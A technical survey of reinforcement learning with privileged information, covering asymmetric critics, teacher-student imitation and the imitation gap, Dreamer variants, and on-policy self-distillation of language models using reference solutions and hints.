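Pinto and colleagues ran the trained policies on a real arm, five times on each of three tasks. The asymmetric method succeeded all 15 times, while the same algorithm with a critic that took images as input never succeeded. The privileged critic was not enough by itself, since the method failed all 15 times without hindsight experience replay, a technique that treats whatever an attempt achieved as though it had been the goal. The method also failed when the simulated images lacked random variation in texture, lighting and camera position.

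The actor in these tasks also lacked very little information. Baisero and Amato point out in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) that each image showed virtually the whole workspace. Access to the state mainly meant that the critic didn't have to interpret images, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks in which the agent must act to gather information.

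### How a state-only critic can go wrong

Suppose the agent at the two doors already opens the correct one whenever it has looked, but it looks in only 2 of every 100 attempts and guesses in the rest. Training should make looking more common, since looking is worth 0.9 and guessing is worth 0.

For a critic that reads only the state, the situation is the same before and after the look, because looking doesn't move the prize. Over 100 attempts, this critic encounters 100 situations before the agent's first choice, worth 0.018 on average, and 2 after a look, worth 1 each. If it learns the average of all 102, it values every situation at about 0.04. Training judges an action by $r + V(s') - V(s)$, where $V(s')$ is zero once the attempt has ended. For looking, the two values cancel and only the cost remains:

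| Agent's first action | Critic reads the state only | Critic reads history and state |
|---|---|---|
| Look | −0.1 + 0.04 − 0.04 = −0.10 | −0.1 + 1 − 0.02 = +0.88 |
| Guess (average) | 0 − 0.04 = −0.04 | 0 − 0.02 = −0.02 |

Training shifts probability towards the action with the higher estimated value. With the state-only critic, this agent looks less and less often, while with the other critic it learns to look. If the agent had started out looking in more than about 6% of attempts, the state-only critic would have valued every situation at more than 0.1, and looking would have scored higher than guessing.

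Baisero and Amato prove that the bias is general. Two histories can give an agent the same belief about the state but lead it to act differently, and their values then usually differ. A function of the state alone must give both histories the same expected value, so it is wrong about at least one. The state-only value is often not well defined, because it requires a probability distribution over histories of every length, given the state, and in general no such distribution exists. The critic still produces numbers, but its target changes with the latest training data. Both problems disappear if each observation identifies the state and the policy uses only the current observation, which was roughly the case for Pinto's robot.

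The solution is to let the critic read the history $h$ as well as the state. The history determines how the agent will behave, and the state determines how the environment will respond. Averaged over the states that are possible given the history, this critic's value is exactly the value of the history:

$$V^\pi(h) = \mathbb{E}_{s \mid h}\big[V^\pi(h,s)\big]$$

The policy gradient, the direction in which training changes the actor, depends on the value of the history, so a critic that estimates this value exactly adds no bias.

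Baisero and Amato conjecture that the true state helps the critic because it is a ready-made feature. A critic with only the history must learn which states that history makes likely, and the true state is a sample from this distribution, called the belief. In theory, any other state drawn from the same belief would work as well. They also argue that the state cannot supply a better target, since the value of the history is already the correct one.

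Their experiments covered eight navigation tasks in which the agent must gather and remember information, with 20 runs per method. In two of them, the agent must choose between a path to heaven and a path to hell, and can find out which is which only by visiting a priest. The priest has the same role as the window in the two-door problem, but is further away. Only the critic with both history and state learned these two tasks. It also did best on two shopping tasks, and on the other four it matched the better of its rivals. The state-only critic was competitive on one task and failed completely on four. A critic with only the history is unbiased too, but it failed on the heaven tasks, which Baisero and Amato attribute to how hard it is to learn a useful representation of the history.

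### What the error bounds explain

Critics with privileged information have since helped to train a champion-level racing drone, a superhuman driver in the video game *Gran Turismo* and controllers for plasma in a fusion reactor. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, cite these successes but note that nobody had explained why such critics should speed up learning. An unbiased gradient doesn't explain it, because a critic without privileged information can also provide one.

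An agent can't store an ever-growing history, so it keeps a summary, such as its last few observations. This summary is called the agent state and written $z$. Aliasing occurs when one agent state corresponds to more than one belief, because the summary has lost information that was in the history.

In their example, one door leads to a room with a treasure and another to a room with a tiger. The agent can tell the rooms apart from outside, but both are dark inside, and it can never leave the room it enters. It earns 1 point per step in the treasure room and nothing in the other. An agent that remembers only its latest observation can still act optimally, but a critic that sees only that observation misjudges the doors. It computes each door's value from the value of "dark", which averages over both rooms. With $\gamma = 0.9$, equal chances of starting at either door or in either room, and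 an agent that always enters, the treasure door is worth 9 and the tiger door 0, but the critic values both at 4.5. A critic that also reads the state can distinguish the two dark rooms, so it can learn the correct values.

Lambrechts and colleagues compare upper bounds on the error of a symmetric critic, which reads $z$, and an asymmetric one, which reads $z$ and $s$:

$$\text{asymmetric error} \le \varepsilon_{\text{td}} + \varepsilon_{\text{app}} + \varepsilon_{\text{shift}}$$

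$$\text{symmetric error} \le \varepsilon_{\text{td}} + \varepsilon_{\text{app}} + \varepsilon_{\text{shift}} + \varepsilon_{\text{alias}}$$

The term $\varepsilon_{\text{td}}$ is the ordinary learning error. It shrinks as $K^{-1/4}$ in the number of updates $K$, so halving it takes 16 times as many updates. The term $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ reflects how closely a critic of the chosen form can fit the true values. The critic learns each value partly from its own estimate $m$ steps later, and $\varepsilon_{\text{shift}}$ arises because those later situations differ from the ones it trains on. The fourth term is

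$$\varepsilon_{\text{alias}} = \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\Big\| \mathbb{E}\big[D_0 + \gamma^m D_m + \gamma^{2m} D_{2m} + \dots \mid z\big] \Big\|$$

Here $D_j$ is the total variation distance between two beliefs about the state after $j$ steps, one given the full history and the other given only the agent state. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two beliefs assign to any one event. The expectation is over what can happen when the agent follows its policy from agent state $z$, and the norm is a kind of average over the situations in which the critic trains. Unlike $\varepsilon_{\text{td}}$, this term does not shrink as the number of updates grows.

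The benefit carries over to the policy. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of a policy and $\pi^*$ is the best policy that uses the same agent state, then

$$(1-\gamma)\min_{t}\, \mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)\big] \le \varepsilon_{\text{nac}} + 2\varepsilon_{\text{inf}} + \overline{C}_\infty\big(\varepsilon_{\text{actor}} + 2\varepsilon_{\text{grad}} + 2\sqrt{6}\,\bar\varepsilon_{\text{critic}}\big)$$

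where $\bar\varepsilon_{\text{critic}}$ is the critic's error bound averaged over training. The terms $\varepsilon_{\text{nac}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{actor}}$ shrink with more training. The asymmetric method removes the aliasing term inside $\bar\varepsilon_{\text{critic}}$ and also the inference error $\varepsilon_{\text{inf}}$, a similar sum of differences between the two beliefs.

But $\varepsilon_{\text{grad}}$, the error in reproducing the critic's estimates from the actor's own features, may grow, because an actor without the state cannot reproduce estimates that depend on it. In the two-door example, opening the left door is excellent in one state and terrible in the other, but an actor that hasn't looked must treat both states alike. The total error bound for the asymmetric method can therefore be higher or lower than for the symmetric one. Even if it is lower, that does not prove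 faster learning, because the bound only limits how large the error can be.

The proof also assumes a critic that is linear in fixed features, discrete states and a fixed rule for updating the agent's summary. Practical agents usually learn what to remember, though Lambrechts and colleagues argue that aliasing still affects them, especially at the start of training. The algorithm must also be able to sample from the situations that the current policy visits. Finally, $\overline{C}_\infty$ must be finite, which roughly means that every policy during training keeps visiting everything that the best policy visits, so the proof does not cover an agent that has stopped looking through the window.

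*Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does not need that last assumption, because its algorithm explores deliberately by keeping count of what it has tried. The algorithm learns a model of the environment, approximates the agent's beliefs and uses them to weight the estimates of a critic that sees the state. In tasks with discrete states and a fixed length, it finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability from a number of samples polynomial in the size of the problem, provided that observations carry enough information about the state. As Lambrechts and colleagues note, the result concerns a new algorithm instead of the one in common use, and it includes no direct comparison with learning without privileged information. It therefore shows that learning with privileged information can be efficient, but not how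 much access to the hidden state reduces the number of samples needed.

### Choosing what the critic reads

Outside a simulator, only part of the state may be available during training, for instance from an extra camera in the laboratory. In *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2026) prove that the critic can take as input the history and any signal that depends on the state without biasing the policy gradient. As with the full state, the gradient stays unbiased because the values average out to the value of the history. The theorem holds even for a useless signal, such as a random number, so it doesn't help a designer choose between signals.

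Ebi and colleagues propose two tests of whether a signal helps a critic predict returns. In the first, which is run before training, the designer collects attempts from a random policy and fits a model that predicts both the return and the signal from the history and action. If the model's errors in predicting the signal are statistically related to its errors in predicting the return, the signal carries information about the return that the history lacks. The second test compares two trained critics, one with the signal and one without, to see whether the signal reduces the error in predicted returns.

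They tried both tests on an artificial problem with 20 states, each described by five features. The agent saw features 1 and 2, while the reward depended almost entirely on features 4 and 5. The table shows selected results, averaged over ten runs. The return is the total over all of training, and a low p-value means the test found the signal informative.

| Features the critic reads besides the history | Total return | p-value before training | p-value from trained critics |
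|---|---|---|---|
| None | 106,000 | – | – |
| 1, 2 | 107,000 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 107,000 | 0.07 | 0.009 |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 123,000 | 0.035 | 0.003 |
| All five | 119,000 | 0.038 | 0.07 |

The signal with both relevant features and no irrelevant one scored best on every measure, but its lead over the full state means little because the standard deviation across runs was about 18,000. Passing the tests also does not guarantee a higher return, because better prediction of returns does not always produce a better policy. The signal with features 1 to 4 passed the second test comfortably but led to no higher return than a critic given only the agent's observations.

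On 12 benchmark tasks with 20 runs each, critics given partial signals often matched or beat those given the full state. In the card-matching game *Concentration*, the critic with the full state struggled, probably because the state contained many irrelevant details. In the memory task *Repeat First*, the critic without any privileged information did best. For the six tasks from the suite that includes these two, Ebi and colleagues plot only the best-performing version of their method, which favours it somewhat. The results suggest that giving the critic more of the state does not always help. Choosing the signal also takes extra data and computation, which should be counted against any savings.

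### Privileged information in a learned model

The Dreamer algorithm learns a model of its environment by compressing each observation into a code and learning to predict the next code and the reward. It then trains an actor and a critic on sequences of codes generated by the model. A 2024 variant, the Informed Dreamer, trains the model to predict privileged information instead of the observation.

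In *Reinformed Dreamer*, Lambrechts, Bolland and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in that variant. The encoder produces the code from the observation alone, but the model has to reconstruct the privileged information from that code. If a walker in the mountains observes only a noisy altitude reading, the code cannot contain an exact position, so the model predicts an average of the possible positions. They conclude that the Informed Dreamer gains nothing from extra detail about the state, but suggest that it may benefit when the privileged information leaves out irrelevant parts of the observation.

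The new version of Dreamer adds a second encoder, which reads the privileged information during training. The model learns to predict this encoder's codes, and the ordinary encoder, which sees only observations, learns to match those predictions. After training, the agent needs only the ordinary encoder. Across three task suites, with five runs per method, the new version matched or outperformed both earlier forms of Dreamer in all but four environments.

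It also did at least as well in most environments as Scaffolder, an earlier method that trains two complete models, one with the privileged information and one without. The two methods differed more in computing time. The new version took about 20% longer than ordinary Dreamer to train for a million steps, while Scaffolder took 82% to 117% longer. In the slowest suite, this meant about 12 hours for the new version and 22 for Scaffolder. Sample efficiency is measured in steps, not hours, but a designer with a fast simulator may care more about training time.

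### Teachers and students

Privileged information can also be given to a teacher, a complete policy that a student then imitates. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) used this method in *Learning by Cheating* for driving in a simulated city. Their teacher was given an overhead map of the roads and the position of every vehicle and pedestrian, and it learned to drive by imitating recorded trips. The student saw only images from a forward-facing camera and learned to reproduce the teacher's choices, so neither policy was trained with rewards.

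The division makes each part of the problem easier. The teacher learns to drive without having to interpret images, and the student learns to interpret images with the correct driving decision always available. Chen and colleagues reported that the student completed every task in the original CARLA driving simulator benchmark. The teacher is also more useful than a set of recordings because it can give an answer for any situation, including those the student reaches through its own mistakes. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that students did better when the teacher corrected them as they acted than when they learned from a fixed set of recordings.

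*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) applied the approach to a four-legged robot. In simulation, the teacher's input included 17 hidden quantities, such as the robot's payload, motor strength and ground friction. A small network compressed these into eight numbers, which the teacher used as an extra input while learning to walk by reinforcement learning. The network and the teacher's policy trained together, so the network could keep the information that mattered for walking and drop the rest.

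A real robot cannot measure these quantities directly, but they affect how it moves. On slippery ground, for example, its legs respond differently to the same commands. A second network therefore learned to estimate the eight numbers from about half a second of the robot's movements and commands. On the real robot, the walking policy used these estimates in place of the true numbers and needed no further training.

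The student does not have to recover the 17 quantities themselves. A heavier load and weaker motors may look much the same in a short history and call for similar adjustments. If so, the student has no need to distinguish them. In the simulated tests, estimating the code worked better than estimating the physical quantities. Similarly, in the handwriting experiment by Jonschkowski and colleagues, rough categories of pen paths helped more than exact coordinates.

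### The imitation gap

A teacher at the two doors sees where the prize is. It goes straight to the correct door, earns 1 point every time and never looks through the window, since looking would only cost 0.1. The student does not see the prize. In its position, the teacher's demonstrations open the left door half the time and the right door the other half, so the closest imitation is to choose at random. Its average return is

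$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times(-1) = 0$$

while the best student would look first and earn $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$. The difference of 0.9 is the imitation gap. More demonstrations don't reduce it, because none of them includes a look. Live corrections don't help either. If the student happens to move towards the window, the teacher's advice is still to open a door.

A privileged critic avoids this problem as long as it also receives the history, because it scores the student's actions instead of supplying actions to copy. With such a critic, the agent in the earlier example learned to look and could reach 0.9.

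Hidden information does not always create a gap. The student can infer the legged robot's load and the friction of the ground as the robot walks, so it does not need a separate action to discover them, which the teacher would never demonstrate. Cai and colleagues identify a condition under which imitating a privileged teacher is provably efficient, which is roughly that the current state can always be determined from the history. The two-door problem does not meet this condition before the agent looks.

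The gap can affect safety as well as return. Suppose a parked lorry hides part of a crossing from a driving student, but the student's teacher sees every pedestrian on the map. The teacher slows down only when someone is behind the lorry, and in most cases nobody is. A student that imitates the average demonstration will usually drive past at full speed, although a driver who cannot see behind the lorry should slow down every time. The teacher's excellent safety record is therefore weak evidence that the student will be safe.

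Pinto and colleagues may have observed an early case of the imitation gap. They trained a student to imitate a teacher that saw the full state and solved the tasks perfectly. The student improved quickly at first, then levelled off below the asymmetric method, and on the real arm it succeeded in 3 of 15 attempts. They suggest that the teacher may have relied on information missing from the images. This explanation is hard to reconcile with Baisero and Amato's observation that the images showed virtually everything. The student may have failed for another reason, such as small copying errors that matter when a robot has to grasp a block. The result shows that imitation can fall short, but not that the imitation gap was the cause.

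### Two remedies and what they cost

*Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* (Warrington et al., 2021) introduces A2D, a method that trains the teacher and student together and adjusts the teacher so that imitating it produces the best policy available to the student. In the two-door example, such a teacher would have to look through the window even though it already has the answer. It would earn 0.9 instead of 1, and its student could also earn 0.9.

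*Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability* (2022) points out that A2D requires a differentiable teacher and trains it from scratch alongside the student. A human expert or an existing planning program would not qualify, so the method gives up one of the main attractions of imitation, which is reusing a competent policy that already exists.

Weihs and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, vary how much the student relies on the teacher, without changing the teacher itself. Their method, ADVISOR, trains the student on a mixture of imitation and ordinary reinforcement learning, with weights that depend on the situation. It sets these weights using an auxiliary policy that learns only by imitation and has no more information than the student. The student imitates the teacher where the auxiliary policy can reproduce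 the teacher's choices, and relies more on rewards where it cannot, because the teacher is probably using hidden information there.

In front of the doors, the auxiliary policy is split evenly between left and right while the teacher is certain, so imitation gets a low weight. After a look, the correct door is predictable and the teacher's advice becomes useful. *Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability* notes that ADVISOR requires training an additional policy, and proposes a method that can use a fixed teacher immediately. With ADVISOR, the student must also still do the hardest step by trial and error, which is to discover that looking through the window is worth 0.1. If the window were a long walk away, the teacher would be little help in getting there.

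*Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (Hu, Wang et al., 2025) combines a privileged critic with imitation to train robots that have to act in order to see what they need. The policy learns to reproduce recorded actions from partial observations, and a critic with privileged information gives more weight to actions that lead to a better return than expected. An action that gathers information, such as looking through a window, can therefore get more weight than a guess. This would be impossible if the only examples came from a teacher that sees everything, because such a teacher never needs to look. However, the method only works if the recordings include some of these information-gathering actions.

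## Answers, hints and written rules in language-model training

Trainers of language models also often have information that the model will not have when it is in use. Maths problems come with worked solutions, a program that crashes produces an error message, and a company may have written rules for what its model should refuse. A trainer can easily add any of this to the prompt, but the hard part is training the model to still do well without it.

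Generating text is a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Adding that token to the text gives the next state. Most of the studies below use Qwen3 models, which choose from about 150,000 tokens. If the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" and the model has written "The answer is", "408" is a good action. The reward usually comes only at the end, when a program checks the final answer. For a model that books flights or searches the web, the state also includes the output of its tools, as in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026).

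A single reward at the end of a response gives little information about which of its several hundred tokens were good choices. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, has the model attempt each problem several times and makes the tokens of the better attempts more likely. If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from them. Privileged information can help by showing which steps were wrong or by making a first success possible.

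Unlike the position of a hidden prize or a pedestrian behind a lorry, the answer to a maths problem follows from the problem, so a model can in principle work it out. But a recording of a stronger model serving a customer may contain the customer's name and order number, which the student cannot work out and can learn only by asking.

### A model that scores its own attempts

In on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), the teacher and student are the same model with different prompts. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) describes the procedure that Zhao and colleagues introduced for mathematics. The student first writes an attempt of at most 1,024 tokens, seeing only the problem. The teacher, a frozen copy of the model, then receives the problem, the reference solution and an instruction to produce its own reasoning, followed by the student's attempt. The teacher assigns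 a probability to every possible next token at each position in the attempt, without generating any text itself. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

If $x$ is the problem, $z$ the privileged information and $y$ an attempt of $n$ tokens, the quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} D\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, z, y_{<t}),\; p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

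where $y_{<t}$ is the attempt up to position $t$ and $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are. Only the student's parameters change. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which depends on the order of the two distributions. Suppose that after "The answer is" only two tokens are in play, 408 and 418. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the student gives each 0.5. Then

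$$\text{forward KL} = 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.193$$

$$\text{reverse KL} = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.8} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.2} \approx 0.223$$

Forward KL weights the differences by the teacher's probabilities, and reverse KL weights them by the student's. The two are similar in this example, and both are zero when the distributions match. They differ more when the student gives almost no probability to an option that is still plausible under the teacher's distribution. If the student's probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01, forward KL would be about 0.429 and reverse KL about 0.181. Forward KL therefore pushes the student to give some probability to every option the teacher does, while reverse KL lets it concentrate on one. Zhao and colleagues used forward KL and capped how much any single token could contribute.

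*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) attributes the method's popularity to three properties: every token gets a signal, the teacher needs no extra model, and the feedback covers situations the student actually reaches. The last two also distinguish the method from most of the robot teachers in the previous section, which were separate policies and sometimes taught from fixed recordings.

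Whether OPSD is more efficient depends on whether efficiency is measured in generated tokens or training time. According to Robert and Qader, GRPO generates eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens per problem, while OPSD generates one attempt of up to 1,024 tokens and reaches similar accuracy in mathematics. But in the same comparison, a training step on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model took 20.6 seconds with OPSD and 11.2 with GRPO, so OPSD saves time only if it needs proportionally fewer steps.

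Error messages can take the place of reference solutions if the environment provides them. In a closely related method by Hübotter and colleagues, the student writes a program, the computer runs it, and the teacher scores the program again with the resulting error message in its prompt. Robert and Qader report a score of 48.8% on a coding benchmark, compared with 41.2% for GRPO.

### Training teacher and student in one set of weights

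A frozen teacher is useful only if the model already knows how to use what it is given. Penaloza and colleagues found cases in which it did not. On a travel-planning task, some kinds of information made the untrained 8-billion-parameter model perform worse than it did with none. Their method, π-Distill, therefore trains the teacher as well. Both roles share one set of weights, and the objective is a weighted sum:

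$$J = \alpha\, J_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\alpha)\, J_{\text{student}}$$

In each round the teacher attempts the task with the privileged information in its prompt. The first term rewards the teacher for succeeding and penalises it for drifting far from what the student would write. The second makes the student more likely to produce the teacher's successful attempts from the ordinary prompt. With $\alpha = 1$ the student improves only because it shares its weights with the teacher. With $\alpha = 0$ only the student trains directly. Because the teacher makes the attempts, rather than the student as in OPSD, training can include successes that the student could not yet have reached.

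Penaloza and colleagues wanted to train models to learn from commercial models that show their actions but hide their reasoning. They took successful examples from DeepSeek-chat-v3.1, a much larger model with 671 billion parameters, and turned them into three kinds of information: the tool calls with their arguments, the tool names only, or a hint that the model being trained wrote after reading the example. They trained on travel planning and shop customer service, then tested on new tasks of both kinds and on airline customer service, which was not in the training data. The strongest baseline imitated DeepSeek's full reasoning, which the new methods did not see, before training with rewards.

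| Method, with Qwen3-8B | Travel planning (%) | Shop (%) | Airline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 23.6 | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| Rewards only | 27.5 | 23.9 | 6.7 |
| Imitation of actions, then rewards | 31.3 | 23.5 | 6.0 |
| Imitation of actions and reasoning, then rewards | 32.3 | 29.1 | 8.0 |
| OPSD with rewards | 37.5 | 27.3 | 14.0 |
| π-Distill, α = 0 | 40.7 | 31.1 | 12.0 |
| π-Distill, α = 0.5 | 41.1 | 30.6 | 7.3 |
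| π-Distill, α = 1 | 44.1 | 29.7 | 9.3 |

The gain on travel planning is large, and the best variant came within a point of DeepSeek itself, which scored 45.0%. On the shop tasks, the lead over the strongest baseline is only 2 points, and DeepSeek scored 51.3%. The airline results are weak evidence because there are only 50 tasks and the standard deviations across three runs are as high as 6 points. Penaloza and colleagues claim a 6-point gain there for π-Distill, but the scores they report show a gain of 4 points for π-Distill and 6 for OPSD.

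The privileged information helped most when it changed the model's behaviour only moderately. For π-Distill, performance tended to fall as the initial gap between teacher and student grew, but a very small gap also caused problems. When the information consisted only of tool names and only the teacher was trained, teacher and student soon became indistinguishable, and the teacher learned to ignore the names. Training both roles equally was the safest choice, coming last in only one of 16 comparisons. OPSD, by contrast, usually did best with the most detailed information.

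The smaller Qwen3-4B also improved on the trained tasks, but results for the two models differed on seven unfamiliar sets of search questions. With the larger model, OPSD and two of the three π-Distill variants beat the baseline trained on DeepSeek's reasoning. With the smaller model, that baseline scored highest, and OPSD lost a good deal of accuracy. Training with rewards alone left both models less accurate than they were before training.

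*PR-OPD* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for OPSD. In a simulated household with text commands, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 23.4% after OPSD, the same as without training, and 66.4% after GRPO. In a simulated web shop, it scored 1.6% after OPSD and 55.5% after GRPO. Penaloza and colleagues' version of OPSD keeps the task reward in its objective, which may explain much of the difference between the two papers' OPSD results.

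Li and colleagues propose another explanation. Their privileged information was a short list of lessons that the model wrote after each attempt. With this list in its prompt, the model's success in the web shop rose from 42.2% to 56.2%. Adding a list changed the probabilities of fewer than a quarter of the tokens in the model's earlier attempts, but it changed the network's internal activations for over 80% of them. They concluded that matching probabilities passes on only a small part of the benefit, so they trained the student to match the teacher's activations as well as to earn rewards. The student reached 71.1% success in the household and 67.2% in the shop. However, the token counts come from the household, while the rise in success from adding a list comes from the shop. Changing a small share of tokens may also be enough to pass on much of the benefit, because one changed word in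 a command can decide an episode.

### What the information itself contributes

A student can improve over the untrained model without learning anything from the solution, because the teacher may differ from the student in other ways and any long text in the prompt can alter the teacher's style. Several studies in 2026 tested for this by changing or removing the information while keeping the rest of the training the same.

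Part of the effect comes from running the student and teacher in different modes. A Qwen3 model can write long reasoning before it answers, in "thinking" mode, or respond directly. In the original recipe, the student responds directly in its training attempts, while the teacher scores them in thinking mode, so the student can learn from the teacher even when the teacher has no solution. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, using 5,319 maths problems. Each problem has six versions of the privileged information, from the bare answer (13 tokens on average) to a complete record of the reasoning (4,916 tokens), and all six end with the same answer.

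Zhang and colleagues varied what the teacher saw when training a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. The model gained 1.8 percentage points on new problems when the teacher saw no solution, 1.7 when it saw the answer to a different problem, 2.4 when it saw the correct answer or the complete reasoning, and 3.1 when it saw a polished solution. So more than half of the largest gain was possible without showing the teacher a solution. The extra 1.3 points from the polished solution were not statistically significant after a correction for having tested six versions. The complete reasoning helped a second model, SmolLM3-3B, more clearly, adding 2 points halfway through training. But by the end, every version tried on SmolLM3 had left it worse than before training, and the complete reasoning only reduced the decline.

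Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, gave the teacher a worked solution to another problem and told it that this was neither a solution nor a hint for the present one. The student did as well as with the correct solution or better. With Qwen3-8B, the average over three sets of competition problems rose from 20.4% to 31.1% with the correct solutions and to 41.4% with the unrelated ones. They then ran a longer series of controls on Qwen3-4B, with teacher and student both responding directly, so that the difference between modes could not play a part:

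| What the teacher saw besides the problem | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| (Model before training) | 18.7 |
| Nothing | 0.8 |
| The correct answer only | 15.3 |
| The correct worked solution | 23.1 |
| Worked solutions to other maths problems | 26.1 |
| The same algebra solution every time | 28.5 |
| That algebra solution with an error in it | 29.6 |
| A solution to 1 + 1 | 4.3 |
| Worked solutions to physics problems | 15.9 |

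The teacher clearly doesn't need a correct solution here, but it does seem to need to have read a substantial piece of mathematics. Zhang and colleagues point out that a teacher with the same prompt, mode and settings as the student would agree with it at the start and so have nothing to teach. The fall from 18.7% to 0.8% in the second row therefore suggests that something else in the training damaged the model. If so, a worked example may help partly by protecting against that damage, and its benefit could be smaller in a set-up that doesn't cause it. Each row also comes from a single training run.

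Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that the student's score fell by about 2 points when they replaced a polished solution or a list of key steps with one of similar length from another problem. The two studies used different models and modes for this test, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that the content of a solution adds a couple of points at most in these experiments, and that its effect on the teacher's style can matter more.

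*What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared five forms of help: a full solution, the name of a method, a general framing of the problem, the problem's category and the bare answer. The full solution was best for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, at 43.9%. A vaguer hint scored slightly higher than the full solution at 4 billion parameters (64.8% against 63.4%) and at 8 billion (68.2% against 66.7%). When Tian and colleagues repeated the comparison with three training runs, the advantage of the general framing and the category over the full solution shrank to between 0.3 and 1 point for the two larger models, and there was no advantage for the smallest. The full solution changed the teacher's probabilities most at every size, so the size of that change does not predict how much the student will learn.

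These scores are each model's best results from several points in training, which inflates them for all the methods. Tian and colleagues also did not train a student whose teacher saw no hint. Much of the smallest model's rise from 35.9% to 43.9% could therefore come from the difference between thinking and direct responses that Zhang and colleagues identified.

Robert and Qader conclude from this literature and from robotics that privileged information helps only if the student can reconstruct it when it acts, so they rank the bare answer as the riskiest kind. This rule fits the legged robot, which could infer its load from its own movements, but it fits the language-model results poorly. In Tian and colleagues' experiment, the bare answer did as well as the full solution for the two larger models. A solution to a different problem also helped, although the student couldn't have reconstructed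 it. The rule assumes that the student learns the content of the information, and the controls put that in doubt.

A more promising idea is to fit the information to the student's attempt. Robert and Qader describe an experiment by Kara and Ersoy in which a separate model wrote a critique that repeated the correct steps of an attempt word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones. Students taught this way scored 5.3 points higher than those taught with reference solutions. The reference solutions changed the teacher's probabilities throughout, even where the student was right, while the critiques changed them mainly at the errors. However, this method needs a competent critic, which removes some of the resource savings of having a model teach itself.

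### Why reasoning models can get worse

The strongest warning about OPSD is a reported loss of up to 17%, which Robert and Qader trace to *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026). In that paper, Kaur, Ri and colleagues tested five models that reason at length before answering, and measured the average share of correct answers over 16 attempts at each problem. The loss is relative, so a model that had solved 60% of problems would fall to about 50%, not 43%.

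Giving the models a full solution produced the best results when they had to answer briefly, but this advantage turned into a loss as they got more room to reason. Giving them only the answer left their performance close to where it had started.

Robert and Qader add that the same information helped instruction-tuned models, which respond without long reasoning, but they give no figure for the gain. The nearest comparison is Qwen3-8B in direct mode, which improved by about half, from 20.4% to 31.1%, in Ichihara and colleagues' experiment. However, the same model averaged 62.1% on the same three competitions without any training in Tian and colleagues' tests. Their untrained models score far higher than Ichihara and colleagues' direct-mode ones, so they were almost certainly in thinking mode. The gain in direct mode may therefore recover a small part of an ability the model already has. Zhang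 and colleagues reach a similar view from their own results, because much of the improvement was on problems the untrained model could already solve when it reasoned at length.

One explanation for the losses starts from what the teacher's scores measure. At the beginning of training teacher and student have the same weights, so the only difference between them is the information $z$. For a token $y_t$ the difference in log-probability is

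$$\ln\frac{p(y_t \mid x, z, y_{<t})}{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

which is the pointwise mutual information between the token and $z$. It is positive for tokens that the solution makes more likely and negative for those it makes less likely. A model that is working something out often writes "wait" or "let me check" and then changes course. A teacher that has read the solution has little reason to. If "wait" has probability 0.10 without the solution and 0.02 with it, the difference is ln 0.2, or about −1.6, and training makes the student less likely to stop and check. It is a version of the imitation gap, with checking in the role of the look through the window.

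The evidence for this account is mixed. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that every kind of solution lowered the probability of such words. But this also happened with direct responses, where training improved the model, so the lower probabilities cannot by themselves explain the harm. When they left these words out of the training objective, the student used them about as often as before and its accuracy did not improve. They also reproduced the reversal in both model families, where training on long reasoning turned gains into losses even with the same teacher and solutions. But these runs trained on only the first 1,024 tokens of each attempt, which is all of a direct response and only the opening of a long one. The mode, the length and the share of the text with a training signal therefore all changed together.

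Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering the Teacher*, tried a stronger intervention. They identified one direction in the network's activations that corresponds to reconsidering a step and another that corresponds to mentioning a reference solution, and adjusted the teacher along both while it scored the student's attempts. They report higher accuracy than ordinary OPSD on two sets of competition problems, and a rate of reconsideration that returned to the original model's level. This is compatible with the failed intervention by Zhang and colleagues, who removed a penalty on reconsidering but did nothing to encourage it. The second direction addresses another side effect, in which students justify a step by citing a reference solution they were never given. Penaloza and colleagues had noticed something similar in their agents, where words such as "hint" produced unusually large differences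 between teacher and student. Penalising these words made little difference to the final scores.

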